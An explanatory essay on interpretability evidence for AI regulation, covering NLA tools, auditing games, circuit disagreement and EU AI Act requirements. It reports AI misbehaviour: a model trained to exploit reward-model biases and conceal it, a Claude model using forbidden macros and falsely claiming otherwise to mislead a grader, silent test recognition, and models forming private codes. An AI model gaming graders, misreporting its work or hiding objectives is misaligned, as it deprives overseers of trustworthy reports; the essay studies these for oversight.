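A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the end of that line, before the model wrote a rhyme, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the model's most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

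The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check claims only by comparing them with the text in front of the model, which is not possible for a claim that the model suspects something.

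Another danger is that the two models develop a private code, in which words stand for something other than their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carried most of the information. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models consistently developed private codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the correct descriptions. The paper argues that the training objective causes this weakness, regardless of the model or its size.

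The results are compatible, because Anthropic first trained its verbalisers to write ordinary summaries, which may have kept their language readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce such a code. A good reconstruction therefore does not prove that a description is true.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test an auditing method by hiding something in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

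To create this objective, they first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

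Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth had only ordinary access and failed. This suggests that deeper access helps auditors, but not that interpretability was why the three teams succeeded, because they also tested the model's behaviour and searched its training data, which included the documents about the fictional study. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helped.

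Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tools more directly, on a version of the same model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. They varied the tools given to an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which audited the model and wrote a report. The agent succeeded if it found the root cause, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
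|---|---|---|
| None | Agents found the root cause in some runs | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the fictional study | No benefit; searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective from the model alone. This matters for outside auditors, who may not receive the training data. According to the website Noqta, however, these agents found the hidden motivation in only 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the alternatives. A single audit that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe. If each run had an independent 15% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one correct report about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰), but an auditor who didn't already know the answer would still have to work out which reports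 were correct.

The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the researchers read the activations from a layer where earlier work had found traces of the hidden objective. A real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose, and when the researchers used a later one, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Another Claude model graded the reports, and the researchers had changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the audited model's internals. The change was reasonable, because the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the tool they were introducing.

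*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on other models, including some trained not to reveal a secret word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by translating the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. They also tried to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. NLAs did better than a method that used only outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models' internals. The best tool therefore seems to depend on what is hidden, which an auditor can't know in advance.

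### Internal evidence in developers' published assessments

Anthropic used NLAs to check Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the user had mentioned vodka. To test whether this caused the Russian answer, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian well before "vodka" appeared. The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language.

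The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the researchers reached the explanation from the activations before confirming it in the training data.

A case from the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to confirm. The model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model meant the line to mislead a grader, although its written output contained no such reasoning. The false line is visible in the code, but the only evidence for the motive comes from the NLA.

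Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of records for 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried.

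These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. The tool can also miss obvious cases. In one evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each very long response. Outsiders can't repeat these checks without the weights of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models.

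### When several explanations fit

Two peer-reviewed studies of the same kind of small network reached contradictory conclusions about how it worked. The network had learned to take two shuffles of a few objects and work out the result of doing one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that it represented each shuffle as a grid of numbers and multiplied the grids, while in 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorted the shuffles into sets and used the overlaps between the sets. A third study, by Wu and colleagues in 2025, found that both were partly right. Lan and colleagues report that the two accounts could not be compared directly because the studies used different experimental methods.

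The network was tiny compared with a commercial language model, and specialists had reviewed both papers. An assessor who received only one of the papers would have had little reason to doubt it.

Sometimes further research can't identify a single correct explanation because several fit equally well. Suppose a simple credit network has two internal units, each of which outputs 1 if an applicant has at least two missed payments and 0 otherwise. The network refuses the applicant if the two outputs add up to 1 or more. Either unit alone reproduces every decision, so a researcher could truthfully present either one as a complete circuit with no unnecessary parts. If she removed only one unit, no decision would change, and she might wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

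Lan and colleagues cite research arguing that this problem may be fundamental, because several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. Other theoretical work suggests that a common way of matching a network's parts to the steps of a proposed algorithm can be so flexible that a good match is very weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. If both units respond to missed payments, the bank can learn from either account which fact caused the refusals. But to remove the rule, the bank must find both units.

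### Comparisons with simpler methods

Simpler methods often match or outperform examining a model's internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark AxBench, on which prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at changing a language model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that plain probes beat probes built on sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in prompts.

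In the auditing experiment with the fictional Oxford study, agents that could search only the first-stage training data found the invented documents almost at once by looking for "reward model". A regulator with the power to demand training data might therefore learn more from a text search than from an expensive study of activations.

Orgad and colleagues still expect interpretability to help explain why a model fails, because ordinary tests can detect a failure without revealing its cause. They also doubt that outside testing alone can establish that a model has no hidden backdoor. The Russian answers support the first point, because the tests had already revealed the fault and the internal evidence helped the researchers find its cause.

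### How could an assessor check a finding?

There is no standard procedure for auditing an interpretability experiment, according to Lan and colleagues. They list common mistakes and ways to catch them.

| Method | Common mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Assuming that the model uses whatever the probe detects | Change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Activation patching | Relying on one kind of corrupted prompt | Repeat the test with several kinds and report how much the results vary |
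| Sparse autoencoder | Assuming that a feature responds to every example of its concept | Count the examples it misses and test its effects |
| Steering (changing activations to alter behaviour) | Assuming that the effect will hold for unfamiliar inputs | Test it on varied inputs |

They also recommend trying any method on a random network, testing the explanation on new data and reporting cases where it fails. They describe these guidelines as high-level and expect them to become more detailed. For example, an assessor told to "test it on varied inputs" wouldn't know how many inputs are enough.

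Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. They compare this with medicine, where the GRADE framework helps people judge how certain a study's evidence is. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist, or trusting an audit system before people have tried it in practice. That caution is sensible, but it means assessors won't have a ready-made standard soon.

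Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, with a protocol for applying it. The causal concepts they set out help to separate claims that people often confuse:

- A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it.
- It is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour by itself.
- A simplified account is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a step in the account has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

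In the network with two identical units, neither unit is necessary because each is sufficient on its own. The patching experiment closed 70% of the gap, which is evidence of partial sufficiency but not of necessity. An assessor could therefore ask a provider whether it is claiming sufficiency, necessity or both, and which experiment supports each claim. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence.

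Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by whether anyone can act on it. Their criteria include beating standard methods such as prompting, working across different settings and random starting points, and giving the intended audience a useful explanation. A true finding could fail this test if, for example, an engineer correctly identified a circuit that nobody might be able to use to improve the credit network or explain a refusal.

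### Anthropic's change of aims

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

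One reason is that researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms but have had more success translating activations into text. Text-based tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team also expects to learn less in future from reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs evidence from inside its models to investigate incidents, including the cyberattacks by its models, because those investigations often depend on what led a model to act.

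Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Two leading teams have therefore stopped making full mechanistic understanding their main goal, at least for now, although both still consider internal evidence useful.

Others are more hopeful about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most individual units are understandable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at Goodfire counted each unit's positive and negative activity separately. They estimated that about 90% of units had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found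 only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

If he is right, engineers could study a network's units directly and would need sparse autoencoders less. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even a correct label for every unit would leave much of the credit network's decision unexplained, because the decision depends on how the units combine.

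## Which technique could meet which requirement?

A company can meet the wording of most requirements in the three frameworks with behavioural tests and ordinary design records. Explanations of individual outputs matter most when somebody has to dispute or override a decision. No clause requires mechanistic evidence, but such evidence could contribute most to judging whether an advanced model hides dangerous behaviour, where tests are weakest.

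A technique can also meet the wording of a clause without providing the understanding the clause is meant to ensure. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) similarly distinguish what is legally sufficient from what an independent verifier can check. For example, a developer may satisfy a law by documenting its own tests, while outsiders still cannot confirm that its model is safe.

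In the tables below, the verdicts on each technique are about the requirement's wording, and the last column is about understanding. "Suffice" means the technique would probably be enough when combined with design records. "Help" means it contributes but is either not enough or not necessary. The verdicts are judgments, since no court or authority has ruled on them.

### A decision tree that scores loans

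Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a decision tree. The refused applicant's file goes through three questions:

- Does she have two or more missed payments? Yes, two.
- Does she owe more than €10,000? Yes, €12,000.
- Has she been in her job for less than five years? Yes, four.

Every applicant with these answers scores 54. Applicants with two missed payments and debts of €10,000 or less score 63, so she would have got the loan if she had owed €2,000 less. Her path through the tree is an output explanation, and the whole tree is mechanistic evidence that anyone can read.

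| Requirement | Behavioural tests | Her path | The whole tree | Would people understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting output (Article 13) | Suffice, unless the article requires explanations | Helps | Helps | Yes, officers can follow each score |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Suffice, if they also test the overseers | Helps | Helps | Yes, if officers also know the error rates |
| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86) | Add nothing | Suffices | Adds nothing | Yes |
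| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Suffice | Adds nothing | Helps | Yes |
| MEASURE 2.9 | Help | Helps | Suffices when combined with tests | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 controls | Suffice | Helps, if explainability is an objective | Helps, if explainability is an objective | Yes, but the controls don't require it |

Showing the applicant the whole tree adds nothing under Article 86, because the tree may have hundreds of endpoints and the applicant reached only one. The Court of Justice has already rejected a bare formula as an explanation under the GDPR, and a full diagram of the tree would have the same fault. The authorities, however, can use the whole tree. Its parameters are its questions and cut-offs, such as €10,000, so the bank can state the relevance of each one, which satisfies every reading of Annex IV's unclear phrase "relevance of the different parameters".

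Even this complete and readable mechanism can't replace tests. Like the old scorecard, the tree doesn't show whether its scores are too low for self-employed people. An engineer may see that the tree uses postcodes, but she needs data about who lives in each one to find out whether postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin. Mechanistic evidence about a less readable model wouldn't answer these questions either.

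### If the bank kept its neural network

If the bank used a neural network, it would have to choose an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether similar cases get similar explanations. Sovrano and colleagues then decided which properties each article requires and calculated a score between 0 and 1.

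For Article 86, they require an explanation to be faithful, robust and short. SHAP's ratings are 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for using few facts, so its score is:

(5/5 + 4/5 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.80

SHAP ranked first for Article 86, for Articles 13 and 14 together, and for technical documentation. LIME scored only 0.40 for Article 86 under the same formula, mainly because its explanations change between runs and are easy to manipulate.

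Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. The ratings are judgments based on published research. ChatGPT produced initial estimates, and the researchers changed all of them. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the ranking, but did not report a similar check on the ratings.

The ranking may also place the wrong method higher for the refused applicant. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scores about 0.67 under Article 86, reduced by the lowest possible rating for stability. But the bank can check a counterfactual by running the network again, while SHAP doesn't reliably show her what to change. The scores are more useful for ruling methods out. For example, Sovrano and colleagues exclude DiCE from technical documentation because it explains individual cases and can't describe the whole system.

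*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes adding a card that states what an explanation can and cannot show. Based on a legal analysis, it argues that such cards could help companies meet the AI Act's transparency duties. A card for SHAP might state that the values compare the applicant with all other applicants and don't show what would reverse the decision. Adding a card takes little effort and would prevent some common mistakes. It wouldn't make an unstable explanation stable, so small changes in an applicant's data could still lead to different counterfactuals.

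### A language model that ranks job applicants

The hiring company rents a language model, which reads each CV and writes a short assessment and a score. Employers then see a ranked list.

| Requirement | Behavioural tests | Output explanations | Mechanistic evidence | Would people understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting output (Article 13) | Suffice, unless the article requires explanations | Help | Adds little | Partly: employers learn how often scores mislead |
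| Oversight (Article 14) | Suffice, if they also test the recruiters | Help, but may mislead | Adds little | Only if recruiters can spot wrong scores |
| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86) | Add nothing | Suffice, if true | Could help to check the reason | Only if the reason is true |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Suffice | Help | Helps | Authorities learn how well the tool works, but little about how it works |
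| MEASURE 2.9 | Help | Suffice when combined with tests | Helps | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 controls | Suffice | Help, if explainability is an objective | Adds nothing | Not necessarily |

The gap between wording and understanding is widest in the oversight row. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" an output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. They think a picture highlighting influential inputs could technically comply. A recruiter who trusts false reasons written by the model is worse off than one who has no reasons and reads the CV herself. The company should therefore test whether recruiters catch more wrong scores with the explanations than without them.

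Explaining a ranking to a rejected applicant has two extra difficulties. Her position depends on who else applied, so a score of 71 might put her fifth one week and fiftieth the next. A language model may also give the same CV different scores on different runs. If her score varies between 68 and 74 for the same CV, a two-point rise after the employer removes one entry could be due to chance. The employer should score both versions many times and compare the averages. If removing her parental leave raises the average from 71 to 79, the employer can tell her that this entry lowered her score.

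Mechanistic evidence could help the company find forms of discrimination it hasn't thought of. Scoring pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name shows whether names affect the score, but somebody has to think of testing names. Suppose the company uses a model with downloadable weights, and an engineer finds an internal pattern that tracks applicants' sex. Suppressing the pattern changes many scores. She finds that "netball captain", a phrase nobody had thought to test, is among those that activate it most. The company can then confirm the finding by changing that phrase and scoring the CVs again. It would submit this behavioural test, which it would not have designed without the internal evidence.

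If the tool also searches the web and emails referees, the company needs a record of what the tool did. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), compliance for such agents will probably depend less on the model's written reasoning than on records of what the agent received, which tools it used, who approved its actions and what resulted. An applicant whom the tool confused with somebody of the same name could use these records to prove the mistake.

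### A frontier general-purpose model

Articles 13, 14 and 86 concern high-risk systems, so they apply to a hiring tool built on a frontier model but not to the model itself.

| Requirement | Behavioural tests | Output explanations | Mechanistic evidence | Would people understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Suffice | Add nothing | Helps | Authorities learn how the developer built and tested the model |
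| Evaluation (Article 55) | Probably suffice today | Help | Helps, especially if the model recognises tests | For many capabilities, but not for hidden objectives |
| MEASURE 2.9 | Help | Suffice when combined with tests | Helps | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 controls | Suffice | Help, if explainability is an objective | Adds nothing | Not necessarily |

Article 55, the hardest case, requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests. Developers can run these without studying the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for many claims. A model that completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks has some ability to hack, and tests can also set upper bounds on a model's bias or errors under specified conditions.

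They think tests can't support claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective in every test gives the same results as a model that has none. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has such an objective. If the model would never reveal it in a test, 10,000 clean tests leave that chance at 1%. But if the model would reveal it once in every 1,000 tests on average, the chance of 10,000 clean results is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%, and the evaluator's estimate would fall from 1% to below one in a million.

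The disagreement therefore depends partly on how reliably models can hide an objective, which nobody knows for future models. Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has no hidden objective if it would hide one carelessly, but almost worthless evidence if it could hide one perfectly.

Article 55 doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, but a government or customer may mistake compliance for such proof.

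Probes can help detect deception, but they don't establish its absence either. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe with a 95% detection rate would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. A developer could investigate the flagged responses, but the probe would still miss five deceptive ones, and it might miss more if a new model deceived people in a different way.

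### Glassbox: AI Act paperwork from circuits

Some products are meant to turn evidence about a model's internals into compliance documents. One example is Glassbox, an open-source toolkit by Ajay Pravin Mahale, who describes it as a master's research project in Germany. It finds the components that most affect a language model's answer to a prompt, grades the resulting circuit from A to D and drafts the nine sections of an Annex IV file. The claims on its promotional website are much stronger than its documentation supports.

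| Claim on the website | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "Accepted by EU notified bodies" | The website names no notified body. The documentation says reports don't replace a notified body's assessment |
| Point 2(d) of Annex IV "demands circuit-level documentation" | Point 2(d) concerns training data |
| "Court-ready" evidence | The documentation calls the reports drafts, which responsible people must review, complete and sign |
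| "Peer-reviewed" methodology | The documentation mentions a submission to a workshop but no acceptance |
| Deadline of August 2026 | Annex III duties now start in December 2027 |
| Fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover | The limit is €15 million or 3%, as the documentation correctly states |

Some of these errors may be due to age, because the website describes version 2.0.0 and the documentation covers version 4.2.6. The deadline was correct until the July 2026 amendment, but Annex IV has never required a circuit analysis.

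The claim about notified bodies matters most because a buyer might take it as official approval. The website also mentions acceptance in "pilot audits" but does not say who ran them or when. A notified body could have looked at a report in a voluntary trial, but it could not yet have accepted one in a mandatory assessment because those duties haven't begun. Glassbox uses credit scoring as an example, but there the provider normally assesses itself, so a notified body's acceptance would have little relevance.

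Glassbox's documentation also contradicts itself. One example labels a credit-scoring system "COMPLIANT", and another says that a circuit's grade "meets Article 15(1) accuracy threshold". Article 15 contains no such threshold. But the legal notices say that no EU body has endorsed the grades, that they rest on a single test prompt and that they don't determine whether a system meets Article 15.

The grades depend mainly on F1, which here combines how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's answer with how much the answer worsens when the circuit is removed. Glassbox's scale requires an F1 of at least 0.65 for a B, yet its benchmark for a credit prompt gives GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, a B for 0.61. On a standard language task, F1 falls from 0.488 for GPT-2 Small to 0.279 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.159 for GPT-2 Large. All three are tiny compared with current commercial models,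 so the benchmarks give a buyer little reason to expect a good explanation of the model behind a real hiring tool. If the buyer rents its model and has no access to the weights, Glassbox uses behavioural tests instead, and the report contains no circuit.

### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

Mahale's later research casts more doubt on such reports than the errors on his website do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asked whether competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would submit compatible statements to a regulator. He studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

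Published studies make different choices about how to find circuits. Mahale varied seven of these choices, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. He then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of those 7,561, picked at random, gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that many components in the model's early layers produce the behaviour. The next most common (28%) was that a few components in the late layers produce it. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

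Standardising the most influential choice, the measure of a circuit's quality, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% still disagreed. A provider could therefore choose defensible settings that produced a convenient statement, and an assessor using other defensible settings might well get a different one.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run his planned replication on a second model. Circuits of equal size agreed more often than random sets of connections did, so the circuits did contain some information. But GPT-2 small is among the most studied models, so better agreement in a commercial model would be surprising.

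*Making AI Accountable*, by El Bairi and Hodgkin, makes even broader claims. It describes a system that monitors more than 6,000 concepts inside a model, and claims "100% implementation" of three articles of the AI Act after a hackathon in January 2026. It is a user's post on a forum run by the European Commission, which does not imply the Commission's endorsement. The post gives no error rates for its concept detectors. It also claims to make a model's reasoning observable without the provider's cooperation, but El Bairi explains in the comments that providers of closed models could train the detectors themselves and share the signals, which would require their cooperation.

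*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 publicly available tools and found them useful for getting started but unreliable for establishing compliance. If a tool wrongly labels a hiring system as low-risk, the system's developer may never write the documents or fund the safeguards that the law requires.

### Should the law require evidence from inside the model?

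*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that assurance needs causal evidence from a model's internals. It calls for developers to build models from separable parts and keep records that let auditors trace a decision to the components that caused it. Certifiers could then repeat standard experiments on each new version, and insurers could price the risk of particular failures.

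The case for tracing a model's computation is strongest where a company has a reason to hide something. Research has shown that a developer can manipulate SHAP so that harmless facts appear responsible for the model's output while the model relies on a sensitive one. An auditor who could trace the computation would be harder to fool in this way.

Auditors can't yet do this reliably, as Mahale's results suggest. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the methods have a high cost, need experts and may produce several explanations that fit equally well. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories that fail under scrutiny. A legal duty to submit circuits today would probably produce many such explanations.

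The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. According to Linklaters' *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks*, insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, and should strengthen guardrails and increase human oversight where a system is too complex to explain fully.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that gives the writers' own views, makes a similar proposal for banks. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, it proposes matching the required explainability to the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. Existing rules, if applied strictly, could prevent banks from using the most advanced models, even when those models manage risk better. Regulators could permit such models with safeguards, according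 to a summary by nocash.ro, including a minimum for the capital requirement that a model calculates. For example, if the standard method requires €100 million, the model calculates €50 million and the minimum is 70% of the standard figure, the bank must hold €70 million.

The case for leaving the method open is that companies can use whatever evidence works best, and the law doesn't become outdated when techniques change. A bank also doesn't have to replace an accurate network with a worse model just because the worse one is easier to read. The published headings of the draft European standards on logging and human oversight also leave the method open. This approach works well for claims that tests can settle. Seth and Sankarapu praise Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that turns general principles into specific tests and questionnaires.

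People can judge a model by its results only if they can see them. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a model's hidden objective might have no visible effect until it causes serious harm. A rule that doesn't specify a method will in practice favour behavioural tests, because they are the cheapest evidence available.

Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model optimises for. Yet they describe verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. This is the main obstacle to regulating such hidden risks, and giving regulators more access would not remove it. Developers could not honestly certify that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, even if a law required them to.

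Regulators could ask developers to state what their evidence leaves uncertain and to limit the model's use accordingly. One objection is that this would give developers less reason to pay for better methods. Orgad and colleagues suggest judging interpretability in policy by whether it makes oversight more feasible, costs less than blunt measures such as pausing deployment, and makes sense to non-experts. A correct circuit analysis that only a few specialists can follow would do badly on the last criterion.

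Two of the researchers behind *Interpretability as Alignment* now take a more cautious position. Seth and Sankarapu don't want lawmakers to require mechanistic evidence yet. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

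- a probe that detects such requests from the model's activations;
- an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on;
- a comparison showing that safety training produced the mechanism.

An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment, using pass marks that the developer can't lower, and would publish the result even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts are feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

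They think the most serious objection is that such evidence might be as fragile as the tests it supplements, while looking more impressive. They answer that three separate lines of evidence are harder to get wrong than one. That is reasonable, but all three come from the same developer and the same model, and they acknowledge that a developer could train the model to pass all three. Also, because the trial would check a claim about refusals, even a complete success wouldn't show that the model has no hidden objective, which is the claim they think tests are least able to support.

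Mahale proposes a rule that a standards committee could adopt sooner. A provider would list all the defensible ways to do its analysis, run them and report how many lead to the same statement. If the committee required 80% agreement, the best-known circuit task in his study would fail, because the most common statement reached only 41%. The rule would spare regulators from deciding which method is right. But the provider would choose which methods count as defensible, and those methods could agree on a false statement. Vague statements would also pass easily. In his study, circuits with 5,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, because they included so much of the model.

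Others propose AI control, which limits what a model can do instead of trying to establish its objectives. The developer assumes that the model may be hostile and designs safeguards that should work anyway, such as requiring a person to approve every payment. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control answers a different question, because its safeguards limit the risk only while they work. They also name findings that, within two or three years, would change their minds. One is that ordinary tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release. Another is that internal evidence proves no better than good tests at telling safe models from ones that only appear safe.
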